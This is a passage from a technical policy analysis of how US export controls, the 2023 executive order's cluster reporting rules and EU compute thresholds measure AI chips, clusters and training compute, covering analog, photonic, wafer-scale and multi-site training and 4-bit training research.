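| The score can't be calculated, so the density paragraphs don't apply | None | Outside 3A090 |
| Dividing by almost nothing gives an almost infinite score | Above 5.92 | Full control under 3A090.a |
| The planar dies count after all, because there are no others | 2.2 | Lighter control under 3A090.b |

The December 2023 answers on die area don't address this case. The most natural reading seems to be that the package is released, since BIS told exporters to leave planar dies out of the area calculation and was worried about advanced chips. The gap is limited because a chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more is controlled whatever its area. Six of Google's dies in one package would stay below that threshold, and seven would exceed it.

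The result for a mixed package is odder. Suppose the designer adds a FinFET controller of 20 square millimetres that moves data but does none of the matrix arithmetic. The package, which previously had no density score, now has a counted area of 20 square millimetres and a calculated density of 147. That is about 25 times the limit for full control and seven times the figure for an H200.

BIS could avoid both results by counting every logic die that contributes to TPP, whatever the shape of its transistors. The four-die package would then have a density of 2.2 with or without the controller, and adding idle silicon still wouldn't lower it.

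### Chips that are not for data centres

A performance density threshold that applied to all chips would cover many gaming and laptop chips, because they use the same modern transistors as data-centre chips. Note 2 to the entry therefore exempts chips "not designed or marketed for use in datacenters" if their TPP is below 4,800. The Bureau of Industry and Security said it wanted to keep the new thresholds from covering more of these products as chips improve. Non-data-centre chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more stay in the entry but qualify for the notification procedure.

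This exemption doesn't depend on how a chip calculates, so it works as well for an analog chip in a security camera as for a gaming GPU. It would probably cover most analog processors on sale today, which run small networks in devices. BIS asks companies that want to use the notification procedure for a data sheet or other documents showing how the manufacturer designed and marketed the chip.

The drawback is that identical chips can have different legal statuses if they are marketed differently. A buyer can also put exempt chips in a data centre. BIS evidently saw the risk in trusting a customer's description, because the foundry presumption covers a chip's intended use as well as its speed. In 2023, it asked the public how to distinguish more precisely between harmless chips and those useful for training large models.

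### The same parameters on other machines

The table shows how the advanced-node definition, the area rule and the foundry presumption apply to machines that differ from a GPU. Some of the figures come from the manufacturers.

| Machine | Most advanced logic in it | Area counted for performance density | Foundry presumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cerebras wafer-scale processor | 5 nm | About 46,000 mm² | Applies; 4 trillion transistors |
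| Loihi 2, Intel's spiking chip | Intel 4 | About 31 mm² | Applies, but the count is low enough to rebut it |
| IBM and Micron's analog flash chip | 14 nm | The logic die only | Applies, but the count should be low enough to rebut it |
| Envise, Lightmatter's photonic processor | 12 nm | The electronic dies only | Applies; reportedly about 50 billion transistors |
| PACE, Lightelligence's photonic processor | 28 nm | None | Does not apply |
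| Analog flash chips at 40 nm | 40 nm | None | Does not apply |
| Stacked planar logic at 28 nm | 28 nm | None | Does not apply |

The wafer-scale processor is easy to classify. It is a digital chip with non-planar transistors, and its transistor count is more than a hundred times the foundry limit. Its performance density is relatively low because SRAM fills much of the counted area without adding to TPP. At a TPP of 200,000, a cautious estimate of its dense speed, the density would be about 4.3, less than a quarter of the H200's. The low density doesn't change the classification, because the chip's TPP is far above 4,800.

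Analog chips at 40 nm fall outside all three rules, and their designers have technical reasons for using that node. Flash cells need high programming voltages, which the smallest logic transistors can't withstand. Lower supply voltages also leave less room between an analog signal and the noise. The link between a smaller node and more operations per watt is therefore much weaker for these chips. That may change for designs with a lot of digital circuitry around the analog part. Intel is offering a 12 nm FinFET process, developed with the Taiwanese foundry UMC, for "analog-intensive workloads" such as radio and satellite equipment (Intel, 2026). An analog AI chip made on that process would meet the node test if officials considered it a logic chip.

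Photonic parts gain even less from a smaller node. The channels that guide light across a chip are hundreds of nanometres wide because they carry infrared light with a wavelength of more than 1,000 nanometres, and a 5 nm process can't make them much smaller. The three rules therefore treat a photonic processor according to its electronics. Envise and PACE both multiply with light, but only Envise has a control chip made on a recent enough node to count under the rules.

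Stacking old digital chips is the most practical way around the density limits, but it only works with planar logic. Exporters count every layer of FinFET logic, so stacking doesn't lower the density. If one 14 nm layer has a TPP of 1,500 on 600 square millimetres, two layers have 3,000 on 1,200, and the density stays at 2.5. With planar logic, the counted area is zero no matter how many layers there are. A manufacturer could therefore sell stacks with a TPP just under 4,800 and let customers combine them, which BIS added performance density to prevent.

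Such stacks would use more electricity than modern chips, and heat would limit the number of layers. They are therefore unattractive to anyone who can buy an H200, but a Chinese operator who can't might accept the higher electricity bill. Dongfang Suanxin's planned DF1000, which stacks memory with a 14 nm processor, suggests that stacking can make up for some of the disadvantage of an older node. But the DF1000 falls within the advanced-node definition and is above the main TPP threshold.

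### When transistors don't do the arithmetic

Transistors do the multiplying and adding on a GPU, so a GPU with more of them can usually do more arithmetic. An H100 has about 40 million transistors, including those in its on-chip memory and control circuits, for every trillion 8-bit operations it can do per second.

The IBM and Micron chip multiplies using flash cells, each of which is a kind of transistor. Its four arrays hold about 524,000 weights at four cells per weight, or 2.1 million cells in all, and perform 2.92 trillion operations per second. That is about 0.7 million cells for every trillion operations per second, roughly a fiftieth of the H100's figure. This comparison overstates the flash chip's advantage because it omits the converters and control circuits, and because the analog weights are much less precise.

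Under the foundry rule, however, those cells don't count, because they are on a memory die. The foundry counts only the transistors on the 14 nm logic die, so the count includes nearly everything except the cells that do the multiplication. A designer could bond a much larger flash array to a similar logic die, and the count would rise only by the transistors in the additional support circuits.

The opposite error arises with Envise. If its electronics do have about 50 billion transistors, a transistor count can't rebut the presumption. Yet Envise performs 65.5 trillion operations per second, so even if the photonic part counted towards TPP at 16 bits, the score would be about 1,050, below every processor threshold in 3A090. Unless Lightmatter had approved or authorised status, the foundry would have to treat this fairly slow chip as a controlled one.

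Officials can still use a transistor count to judge, for example, whether the digital part of a hybrid machine is large enough to do serious work alone, but they can't use it to determine how much arithmetic the memory cells or light paths do.

### Do these machines still need advanced chips?

Defenders of the current rules can reply that a useful AI system needs some advanced digital chips, even if other hardware does its matrix multiplication. If so, controls on those chips would limit the whole system.

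Loihi 2 and the Cerebras processor are digital throughout. The IBM and Micron chip needs its logic die to convert signals, and Envise needs its electronics to supply the weights. As built, all four use non-planar transistors.

PACE, which uses 28 nm electronics, and the 40 nm analog chips don't depend on a recent node. Microsoft's analog optical computer uses analog electronics even for the steps between multiplications. A design that uses a recent node doesn't necessarily depend on it either. A 28 nm version of the IBM and Micron logic die would probably be larger and use more energy, but flash cells would still do the multiplying.

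For language models, the answer depends on how much of the work stays digital. If an analog machine matched an H200 and did 95% of the operations in its arrays, its digital part would need a TPP of only about 790. Google's 28 nm chip from 2015 had nearly that much, but it handled only integers, and some of the steps between matrix multiplications usually need floating-point numbers. The digital share would also grow with long texts, because attention multiplies pairs of freshly calculated lists of numbers, which don't suit cells that take a long time to program.

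The reply is much stronger for training, because analog and photonic machines have trained only tiny networks. Even if a developer moved the forward pass of a model as large as today's leading ones to analog arrays, the backward pass would still require thousands of advanced digital chips.

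## Cluster definitions: speed, network bandwidth and a single site

Thousands of chips can train one model only if they can exchange data quickly. Executive Order 14110 therefore defined a computing cluster partly by its network. The export rules define a supercomputer partly by the space it fills, and the first version of the main chip control, in 2022, applied only to chips with fast connections to other chips. All three rules assume the usual GPU cluster layout of the time, with many machines in one place, joined by fast links.

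### The order's cluster

Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large cluster had to report its existence, its location and its total computing power. Until the Secretary of Commerce chose other criteria, the White House order applied this duty to clusters that met three conditions:

- The machines are "physically co-located in a single datacenter".
- They are "transitively connected by data center networking of over 100 Gbit/s".
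- They have a theoretical maximum of 10^20 integer or floating-point operations per second "for training AI".

"Transitively" means that two machines count as connected if data can pass between them through other machines. The word is necessary because most pairs of machines in a large cluster have no direct cable between them.

The order also used this definition for cloud computing. It told the Secretary to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained models that could help with cyberattacks. Under an interim test, a model qualified only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and ran on a cluster that met all three conditions. Developers had to report their own models above 10^26 operations regardless of the cluster they used.

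A foreign customer could therefore avoid the cloud test by failing any one of the cluster conditions, and the speed condition was easy to fail. A cluster with a peak of 5 × 10^19 operations per second is half as fast as the definition requires. At 40% utilisation, it would perform 10^26 operations in 58 days, while a cluster that just met the definition would take 29 days. Both clusters could produce the same model, but the cloud company would have to report only the customer using the faster one.

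### A speed with no bit length

The order does not specify the length of the numbers in each operation, although a chip can usually process shorter numbers faster. Newer chips can calculate with numbers as short as 4 bits. Nvidia began shipping its Vera Rubin systems in August 2026 and rates their GPU, Rubin, at 35,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second for training.

| Chip and number format | Peak speed (trillion operations per second) | Chips needed for 10^20 |
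|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100, 16 bits | 989 | About 101,000 |
| Nvidia H100, 8 bits | 1,979 | About 50,500 |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR, 4 bits | 2,000 | 50,000 |
| Nvidia Rubin, 4 bits | 35,000 | About 2,900 |

Nvidia puts 72 Rubin GPUs in a rack, so 40 racks would be enough. The phrase "for training AI" might exclude number formats that developers use only to run finished models. But Nvidia researchers reported in 2025 that they had trained a model with 12 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens, mostly in a 4-bit format, so a regulator could reasonably count 4-bit operations.

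Rubin is much faster than the H100, but the order's count exaggerates the difference. One Rubin replaces 35 H100s in the table, while its TPP, which accounts for bit length, is about 140,000 based on the training figure, roughly that of nine H100s. The order's threshold corresponds to a TPP of 1.6 billion at 16 bits but only 400 million at 4 bits. A threshold set in TPP would have been the same for all formats.

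The order doesn't specify dense or sparse speed either. At the sparse speed that Nvidia advertises for 8-bit numbers, about 25,000 H100s would reach the threshold. The choice could also decide whether a wafer-scale cluster reaches it. Cerebras advertises that customers can join up to 2,048 of its CS-3 systems, each with a speed of 125,000 trillion operations per second, for a total of 2.6 × 10^20, well above the threshold. If the dense speed is a tenth of the advertised one, the total is 2.6 × 10^19, about a quarter of the threshold.

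The definition may not cover analog machines, because it is doubtful whether currents and light perform "integer or floating-point operations" at all. Even if they do, a cluster has no definite peak speed if its machines have none. For Microsoft's analog optical computer, counting every round of the signal gives a speed about 330 times higher than counting only finished answers. A future installation that reached 10^20 operations per second by the first count would reach only 3 × 10^17 by the second.

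That dispute is a long way off, because reaching 10^20 would take about 1.5 million of Lightmatter's Envise processors or 34 million of the IBM and Micron flash chips. The missing bit length matters much sooner because it affects digital clusters that developers can already build.

### The 2024 reporting proposal

In September 2024, BIS proposed a permanent version of the reporting duty (Federal Register, 2024). American companies and individuals would have had to notify BIS each quarter if they had acquired a large cluster or planned to acquire one within six months. BIS would then have sent them questions to answer within 30 days. BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models or clusters at the time.

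The proposal kept the speed of 10^20 but made it easier to calculate. A multiply-accumulate would count as two operations, which removed the doubt that the word "assignment" created in the order. Speed would be calculated "without sparsity", so 101,000 H100s would still have been needed at 16 bits. BIS also replaced "integer or floating-point operations" with "computational operations" and gave the older phrase as an example. The new wording covers analog machines much more clearly, but BIS did not explain how to count their operations. It also still did not specify a bit length.

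In its proposal, BIS also raised the bandwidth condition from over 100 to over 300 gigabits per second, without explaining why, and dropped the order's requirement that the machines be in a single data centre. Without that requirement, the definition could also cover machines that the order left out. Mayer Brown (2024), a law firm, describes the cluster threshold as higher than the order's, which fits the bandwidth change but not the removal of the single-site requirement.

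It is uncertain how far the proposed rule would have reached beyond a single site, because BIS used two different phrases. The introduction to the proposal refers to machines connected by "networking" of over 300 gigabits per second, while the proposed regulation refers to "data center networking", as the order did. An operator with two sites could argue that a cable between cities is telecommunications, not data centre networking. BIS could answer that it had deliberately removed the words "single datacenter", and that a cable linking two data centres is naturally part of data centre networking.

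Nobody had to settle the point, because BIS had not finalised the rule when President Trump rescinded the underlying order in January 2025. BIS does not appear to have issued a final version since.

### Where to measure the bandwidth

Neither the order nor the proposal specifies where to measure bandwidth, which could mean the speed of one cable or the combined speed of all of a machine's connections. A typical H100 cluster exceeds both thresholds either way, because a server with eight H100s usually has a 400-gigabit network port for each GPU, or 3,200 gigabits per second in total.

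The choice matters for the CS-2, an earlier Cerebras wafer-scale system with twelve ports of 100 gigabits per second each. If the ports are added together, they carry 1,200 gigabits per second and easily meet the order's condition. If they are counted individually, they fail it, because each carries exactly 100 gigabits and the order requires "over" 100. Under that second reading, the builder of a GPU cluster could avoid the condition by installing 32 ports of 100 gigabits in each server instead of eight ports of 400, with no loss of total bandwidth. Adding up each machine's ports seems the better reading, since the order refers to networking and not to individual cables, but a regulation should say so.

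Network bandwidth is also a weaker indicator of what a wafer-scale machine can do. Much of the traffic between processors in a GPU cluster has to leave the chip, but much of it stays on the silicon in a wafer-scale processor. Cerebras puts the internal bandwidth of its current wafer at 214 million gigabits per second, more than 100,000 times what the CS-2's ports can carry. A cluster of such machines could train well on a network too slow to keep GPUs busy. So far, this is a weakness only in principle, because the external connections still add up to more than 100 gigabits per second. If a single machine reached 10^20 operations per second, there would be no "set of machines" and no network to measure, but that would take 800 times the speed Cerebras advertises for one system.

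Optical links easily pass the scope and measurement tests. The order refers to data centre networking of any kind, and engineers already use optical fibre for many connections between racks. Some networks use mirrors to redirect light from one fibre to another, so two machines may be connected during one training run and not during the next. The phrase "transitively connected" leaves unclear whether machines count if they could be connected but currently aren't. An inspector could resolve this by assessing the largest group of machines the operator can connect at one time.

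Optical links have a bigger effect on what counts as a single site. A standard optical module can carry 400 gigabits per second over about 100 kilometres, which is faster than either threshold required. The signal takes about half a millisecond to travel that distance. Once operators can buy such a link, bandwidth can no longer be used to tell whether two machines are in the same building.

### Training across several sites

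Whether developers can train a model across sites depends on how often the sites have to exchange data. In the usual method, the sites exchange their adjustments to the model's weights after every training step.

The model in the earlier example has one trillion weights, and training it takes about 10^26 operations over 1.7 million steps. If the developer wants to finish in 100 days, each step can take about five seconds. In that time, two sites would each have to send the other an adjustment for every weight. At two bytes per weight, that is 2,000 gigabytes, or 16,000 gigabits, per step. The connection would need to carry about 3,150 gigabits per second in each direction, which takes eight links of 400 gigabits per second.

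Training a model across several sites is expensive but feasible for a large company. In December 2023, a few weeks after the White House order, Google reported that it had trained Gemini Ultra on chips in several data centres. Its network was fast enough to keep the sites synchronised, and the chips that had to exchange results in the middle of a calculation were in the same group of machines. In November 2025, Microsoft announced a dedicated fibre network between new AI data centres in Wisconsin and Georgia, designed to let the sites work on the same training run.

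Developers can also reduce the traffic. With DiLoCo, a method Google DeepMind published in 2023, each site trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps before the sites combine their changes. If the two sites in the example exchanged data every 100 steps and used one byte per weight instead of two, the traffic would fall by a factor of 200, to about 16 gigabits per second. The sites could then use a connection too slow to meet the order's network condition. They would also not meet its single-site condition, because they are separate data centres.

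The public experiments over ordinary internet connections have been much smaller:

- In May 2025, the American start-up Prime Intellect released INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion weights that it had improved through reinforcement learning. GPUs in many places wrote the practice answers, while a central group of machines updated the weights. Sending out a new copy of the model took about 14 minutes, at roughly 0.6 gigabits per second.
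- In March 2026, the Templar project reported training Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion weights, from scratch on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Its participants exchanged compressed updates over the internet. By the usual estimate, this took about 4.8 × 10^23 operations, or roughly a two-hundredth of 10^26.

INTELLECT-2 is weaker evidence than it appears, because it spread out the writing of practice answers, which is much easier to spread out than updating weights. Covenant-72B spread out the updates, but it doesn't show that the method would work as well on a model trained with 200 times as many operations. When copies of the model exchange updates less often, they diverge more, which can make the combined model worse. The Google and Microsoft networks are better evidence that the single-site condition is out of date, since they let developers train across sites without changing the usual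 method much.

The single-site condition would have let a developer avoid reporting several smaller sites, such as four with 30,000 H100s each. The developer would still have had to report any data centre that reached 10^20 on its own. At 16 bits, the four sites together reach 1.2 × 10^20, but each has less than a third of the required speed. With Rubin GPUs and a 4-bit count, most sites of that size would exceed the threshold individually. Because the rule doesn't specify a bit length, its failure to count sites together matters less as chips get faster at short formats.

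The remote-access rule of November 2026 handles this better. It counts the combined TPP of linked data centres, so it doesn't depend on a particular bandwidth or a single building. An operator could still argue that the two sites in the example work independently between data exchanges, which would happen only every eight and a half minutes. An official could reply that the sites are producing one model, which seems a stronger argument than any based on measurements of the cable.

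### The supercomputer definition

The export rules use a different definition for supercomputers. The Bureau of Industry and Security introduced it in October 2022 as "a computing 'system'" that meets either of two speeds:

- 100 petaflops at 64 bits
- 200 petaflops at 32 bits

A petaflop is 10^15 floating-point operations per second. The system must reach one of these speeds within a space of 41,600 cubic feet (about 1,180 cubic metres) or less.

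An exporter needs a licence to send many electronic items to China if it knows someone will use them to build, run or repair such a machine. One company complained that the rule could cover a standard laptop. In 2023, BIS extended the rule to other countries under a US arms embargo. No licence exceptions apply, and officials review most applications with a presumption of denial. BIS expected the rule to add five applications a year, compared with 1,600 for its new controls on chips and computers containing them.

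BIS based the volume of 41,600 cubic feet on 400 racks, each measuring 4 by 4 by 6.5 feet, or 104 cubic feet. Together they cover 6,400 square feet of floor. The space can include gaps between racks and adjacent floors of a building. Unlike the order, this definition specifies both the bit length and how close together the machines must be.

An H100 performs about 67 trillion 64-bit operations per second, so about 1,500 of them count as a supercomputer. At 16 bits, those chips would reach only 1.5% of the speed in the White House order. To stay below the supercomputer threshold by spreading the chips out, an operator would have to place fewer than four in each rack's worth of space. That would be awkward and expensive, so the volume condition is hard to avoid within one building. But two separate buildings with 1,000 H100s each would not qualify as a supercomputer, however good the connection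 between them.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) deliberately excluded computers connected over the internet across long distances from its definition of a supercomputer. In its response to comments in 2023, it explained that a typical supercomputer has thousands of cores working together in the same location, with a fast connection such as InfiniBand or Ethernet. This distinction made sense for simulations of weather or nuclear explosions, in which processors exchange results constantly, but it is less suitable for AI training that exchanges data every few minutes.

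The bit lengths also come from scientific computing, and AI chips are moving away from them. Nvidia's B300 performs only about 1.3 trillion 64-bit operations per second, far fewer than the older H100, because Nvidia devoted more of the chip to short formats. About 77,000 B300s would be needed to reach 100 petaflops at 64 bits. B300s can still meet the definition through the 32-bit alternative, since each performs about 75 trillion 32-bit operations per second and about 2,700 of them are enough. A chip designed purely for AI could leave out both formats, and a cluster of such chips would not count as a supercomputer at any size.

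The same is true of analog machines. Their weights are far less precise than 32-bit numbers, so an exporter could fairly report their 32-bit speed as zero. But programmers can build a long multiplication out of many short ones, just as people multiply large numbers digit by digit. The definition refers to "maximum theoretical compute capacity" but doesn't specify whether such software counts. If it counts, a chip with no 64-bit circuits might still have a 64-bit speed.

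| Definition | Speed that counts | H100s needed | Network | Location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House order (2023) | 10^20 operations per second, no bit length | About 101,000 at 16 bits | Over 100 gigabits per second | One data centre |
| Reporting proposal (2024) | Over 10^20 operations per second, dense, no bit length | About 101,000 at 16 bits | Over 300 gigabits per second | Not specified |
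| Supercomputer (2022) | 100 petaflops at 64 bits or 200 at 32 bits | About 1,500 | Not specified | 41,600 cubic feet |
| Remote-access rule (2026) | Over 12 million TPP | About 760 | Not specified | One data centre or several linked ones |

Definitions of whole systems are hard to apply in practice because an operator can add machines later. One commenter warned BIS that a Chinese computer could be below the supercomputer threshold when an exporter checked it, then exceed it after a quiet upgrade with other companies' parts. BIS replied that exporters must assess the information that reaches them in the normal course of business, but need not collect a statement from every computer user in China. A chip's specifications are much easier to check, which is one reason to control chips as well as systems.

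### The limit on connections between chips

The first version of 3A090, the main chip control, was also meant to measure a chip's usefulness in a cluster. It applied to chips with a performance score of at least 4,800 and an "aggregate bidirectional transfer rate" of at least 600 gigabytes per second. This was the total rate at which a chip could send data to and receive data from other chips, excluding volatile memory, which loses its contents without power. HBM is volatile, so a chip's much faster connection to it did not count.

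The limit matched Nvidia's A100, the main AI chip at the time, which connected to other GPUs at 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia responded with the A800, a version for China with the same arithmetic speed but a connection of 400 gigabytes per second. It then made the H800, a version of the H100 with the connection cut from 900 gigabytes per second to 400. The 2022 text covered chips that "have or are programmable to have" the restricted rate, so Nvidia could not have complied by using a setting that the buyer could reverse.

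A slower connection reduces performance. Multiplying 8,192 tokens by a matrix with 8,192 rows and columns takes an H100 or H800 about 1.1 milliseconds at 16 bits. The result fills 134 megabytes. Sending it to another GPU at the one-way rate (half the bidirectional rate) takes 0.3 milliseconds on the H100 and 0.67 on the H800. If the chip has to finish the multiplication before it starts sending the result, the H800 takes about a quarter longer than the H100 to do both.

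Engineers can avoid much of this delay by sending one result while the chip calculates the next. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported in December 2024 that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. It reserved 20 of the 132 processing blocks on each chip for moving data so that the rest could continue calculating. The model has 37 billion active weights, and DeepSeek used 14.8 trillion tokens in the main stage of training, which comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. The bandwidth limit made training less efficient, but DeepSeek still produced a capable model.

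The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) removed the interconnect bandwidth limit in October 2023, although its own explanation is contradictory. When one company asked for a definition of the transfer rate, BIS replied that it "retains this parameter in the revised ECCN 3A090". But the introduction to the same document states that the rule replaces paragraph a, which contained the limit, with simpler paragraphs. A summary in the National Law Review also reports that the limit was removed.

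None of the thresholds in the regulation's new entry includes a transfer rate, and the four technical notes that replaced the old five cover TPP, peak speed, dense matrices and performance density. The reply was therefore a mistake, perhaps left over from an earlier draft. When the entry took effect in November 2023, it covered both the A800, with a TPP of about 5,000, and the H800, with the same 15,800 as an H100.

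Removing the limit also brought in some chips that work poorly together. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card without a dedicated connection to other GPUs, has a TPP of about 5,300. Its slow connection had kept it outside the entry under the 2022 text.

The old limit would have worked badly for unusual machines. The CS-2's twelve 100-gigabit ports carry 150 gigabytes per second in each direction, or 300 in total. If the wafer's own connections were no faster than those ports, the CS-2's processor was outside 3A090 in 2022, even though it was the largest chip on the market. Cerebras didn't have to weaken the processor to keep it under the limit, because most of the traffic that the rule was meant to measure stayed on the wafer.

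Analog chips that keep their weights in place also transfer very little data. For each token, such a chip might receive a list of 8,192 8-bit numbers and pass on another of the same length, about 16 kilobytes in all. It would have to process about 37 million tokens per second to reach 600 gigabytes per second. The 2022 text covered analog chips by name, but its bandwidth condition would have exempted nearly all of them.

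The exception covered only volatile memory, so if a chip read its weights from separate flash memory, that connection counted towards the 600 gigabytes per second. The January 2026 licensing policy does the reverse, since its memory limit counts connections to DRAM, which is volatile, but not to flash.

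## Whether equal counts mean equal capability

Even with accurate counts, a threshold on training compute is useful only if models with the same count are about equally capable. This has been roughly true for models trained at 16 bits on digital chips. With fewer bits, it depends on how the developer trains the model. The evidence from digital chips is also hard to apply to analog machines.

### The argument for a compute threshold

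Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*, defend compute thresholds at length. Lennart Heim also worked on the study by Erben and colleagues, so the two defences are not independent. The argument needs four premises:

- More training operations lead to a lower loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token.
- A model with a lower loss is usually more capable, and a more capable model can do more harm.
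- The relation is similar for all developers, and none of them can cut the operations much without losing capability.
- The developer knows the count before training starts.

The evidence for the first premise comes from scaling laws, formulas that researchers fit to the results of many training runs. A common one is L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E, where L is the loss, N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens and the other letters are constants. Increasing N or D takes more operations and lowers the loss, though never below E. Researchers developed this formula on dense transformers and later fitted similar ones to mixture-of-experts models. All of these training runs presumably used digital hardware, since analog machines have trained only tiny networks.

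The link between loss and capability is weaker. Erben and colleagues report that compute is only weakly correlated with average performance over many tasks and doesn't reliably predict performance on any one task. Heim and Koessler add that larger models did worse on some tasks, and that harm also depends on who uses a model and how well society can defend itself. They call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. But if two models have the same loss, the hardware that trained them probably doesn't make much difference to their capability.

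The third premise is the most disputed. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, points out that Falcon 180B, with 180 billion weights, performs worse than Meta's Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion. But training compute also depends on the amount of training data. Llama 3 8B was trained on about 2,000 tokens per weight, or 16 trillion tokens, and Falcon 180B on 3.5 trillion. By the usual estimate, that took 7.7 × 10^23 operations for Llama and 3.8 × 10^24 for Falcon. The smaller model therefore performs better with about a fifth of the training compute, a smaller gap than the roughly twentyfold difference in weights suggests.

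Another of Hooker's examples, the 176-billion-weight model BLOOM, took about 3.9 × 10^23 operations to train, half as many as Llama 3 8B. A small model that beats a large one is therefore weaker evidence against compute thresholds than it seems. But a fivefold difference between developers is still large for a threshold set at a single number.

The premise that developers can know the count early depends least on the hardware. Erben and colleagues think developers can be confident of the count between a few days and four weeks before the main training run, once they have committed the chips. By then they have settled the network's design and the amount of data. These determine the count for any conventional network, but not for one running on a spiking chip that skips silent neurons.

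### Training with 8-bit and 4-bit numbers

Changing the number format is a good way to test whether all operations contribute equally to a model's performance. The network, the data and the operation count stay the same, so any difference in loss comes from the arithmetic.

Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, trained 465 language models at bit lengths from 3 to 16. Most had between 30 million and 220 million weights, and the team checked its predictions on models of up to 1.7 billion. It found that a low-precision model behaves like a high-precision one with fewer weights. In the scaling law, N is replaced by an effective number of weights:

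N_eff = N × (1 − e^(−P_w/γ_w)) × (1 − e^(−P_a/γ_a)) × (1 − e^(−P_kv/γ_kv))

P_w, P_a and P_kv are the bit lengths used for the weights, the numbers that pass between layers, and the key-value cache, which is the model's record of earlier tokens. Each γ is a fitted constant that describes how sensitive the corresponding part of the model is to rounding.

If every γ is 2, a value chosen only for illustration, shortening the numbers reduces the model's effective size slightly at first and then much more. At 8 bits, each factor is 0.98, and the model behaves as if it had 95% of its weights. At 4 bits, each factor is 0.86, and the model behaves as if it had 65%.

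The largest of these experiments took about 2.7 × 10^20 operations, roughly 1/38,000 of the EU threshold. Kumar and colleagues rounded numbers only in the forward pass, so they did not measure the effect of rounding in the backward pass.

It is also unclear whether the results hold for larger models. Kumar and colleagues concluded that the best precision hardly depends on the compute budget unless model size is fixed. *Scaling Laws for Floating Point Quantization Training* (2025) instead concludes that the best precision rises with the compute budget. It also finds that in low-precision training, adding tokens beyond a certain point makes the model worse. If these findings are right, more operations would sometimes produce a less capable model, and small experiments would overstate how well 4-bit training works at the scale the regulations cover.

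Two other papers are more favourable to short formats. *QuEST* (2025) reports stable training even with 1-bit weights and activations, and finds that about 4 bits gives the best trade-off. *Quartet* (2025) estimates that 4-bit numbers in the forward pass might have been the best choice for models like Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. But that estimate takes speed into account, so a 4-bit operation can be worth less than a 16-bit one and still be the better choice, because the chip can do more 4-bit operations in the same time.

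*Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) reports a much larger experiment, in which Nvidia compared the 12-billion-weight model it trained mostly in NVFP4, its 4-bit format, with an 8-bit version. The 4-bit model's loss was slightly higher, but its accuracy on tasks was largely the same. Switching to 16 bits near the end of training narrowed the gap in loss.

*What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (2026) used a 16-bit baseline and also tested a mixture-of-experts model. It found that developers have to keep some layers at higher precision to recover the lost accuracy. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) compared ten low-precision methods on the same 8-billion-weight model and found that the methods' results differed widely.

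| Study | Model and training data | Operations, by the usual estimate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* | 12 billion weights, 10 trillion tokens | 7.2 × 10^23 | Slightly higher loss than at 8 bits, similar accuracy on tasks |
| *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* | 8 billion weights (dense), or 30 billion with 3 billion active; up to 1 trillion tokens | Up to 4.8 × 10^22 (dense) or 1.8 × 10^22 | Close to 16 bits only if some layers stay at higher precision |
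| *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* | 8 billion weights, 160 billion tokens | 7.7 × 10^21 | Loss 0.87% to 6.53% higher than at 16 bits |

A difference of 0.87% matters because developers have to use many more operations to lower the loss even slightly. The constants Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022, in the paper that introduced the scaling law above, allow a rough conversion from loss to operations. With them, the data term, B/D^β, is 410.7/D^0.28, or about 0.299 at 160 billion tokens.

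The best of the ten methods, which kept the last four blocks of the network at 16 bits, ended with a loss 0.021 higher than the 16-bit run's. By this formula, a 16-bit run would have reached that loss with 79% of the data, so each operation in the best method was worth about 0.8 of a 16-bit operation. The worst method's loss was 0.155 higher than the 16-bit run's, which makes each of its operations worth about 0.23.

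These values are rough because each loss is a single reading from the end of a run, and Hoffmann and colleagues trained on different data. Kumar and colleagues also note that other researchers got different constants when they tried to replicate the 2022 results. Still, the range shows that a 4-bit operation has no fixed value, even when the network, data and number of operations are the same.

Erben and colleagues defend equal counting by stating that, for the same number of operations, a 32-bit model is "only marginally better" than a 16-bit one. They cite no study for this, and their comparison doesn't cover precisions below 16 bits. Hooker disagrees, arguing that a single threshold for integer and floating-point operations makes no sense because lower precision usually harms performance significantly. The newer experiments suggest that Hooker's view is too pessimistic about the best 4-bit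 methods but right about the worst.

The number format also matters after training, when developers often round a model's weights to make it cheaper to run. Kumar and colleagues found that rounding does more damage to models trained on more tokens per weight. Beyond a certain point, extra training makes the rounded model worse. The original and rounded versions have the same training compute, but the rounded one may be much less capable.

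### How the EU count and the export score treat a change of format

The Commission counts every operation equally, while TPP, the export-control score, weights operations by bit length. Suppose a developer runs 5,000 chips at 40% utilisation. Each chip can perform 1,000 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, twice as many at 8 bits and four times as many at 4 bits.

| Number format | TPP of each chip | EU count after 30 days | Time needed for 5.2 × 10^24 operations |
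|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 16,000 | 5.2 × 10^24 | 30 days |
| 8 bits | 16,000 | 1.0 × 10^25 | 15 days |
| 4 bits | 16,000 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 7.5 days |

If the developer switches from 16 to 8 bits and still trains for 30 days, the EU count doubles and just passes the threshold of 10^25, while the chips' TPP stays the same. The model would probably be better than the 16-bit one. If the developer instead uses 8 bits to train the same model on the same data, the EU count doesn't change and the cluster finishes in half the time, but the model would probably be slightly worse than the 16-bit one.

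By the rough conversion above, the EU's equal weighting is close to right for the best 4-bit method, and TPP's one-quarter weighting is close to right for the worst.

A chip just below the export threshold of 4,800 TPP can perform about 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second or 1,200 trillion 4-bit ones. If each 4-bit operation is worth 0.8 of a 16-bit one, the chip's 4-bit mode is worth 960 trillion 16-bit operations per second, more than three times what its 16-bit mode delivers. If each is worth only 0.23, the 4-bit mode is slightly worse than the 16-bit mode. A better training method could therefore triple the chip's value to a buyer without changing its TPP.

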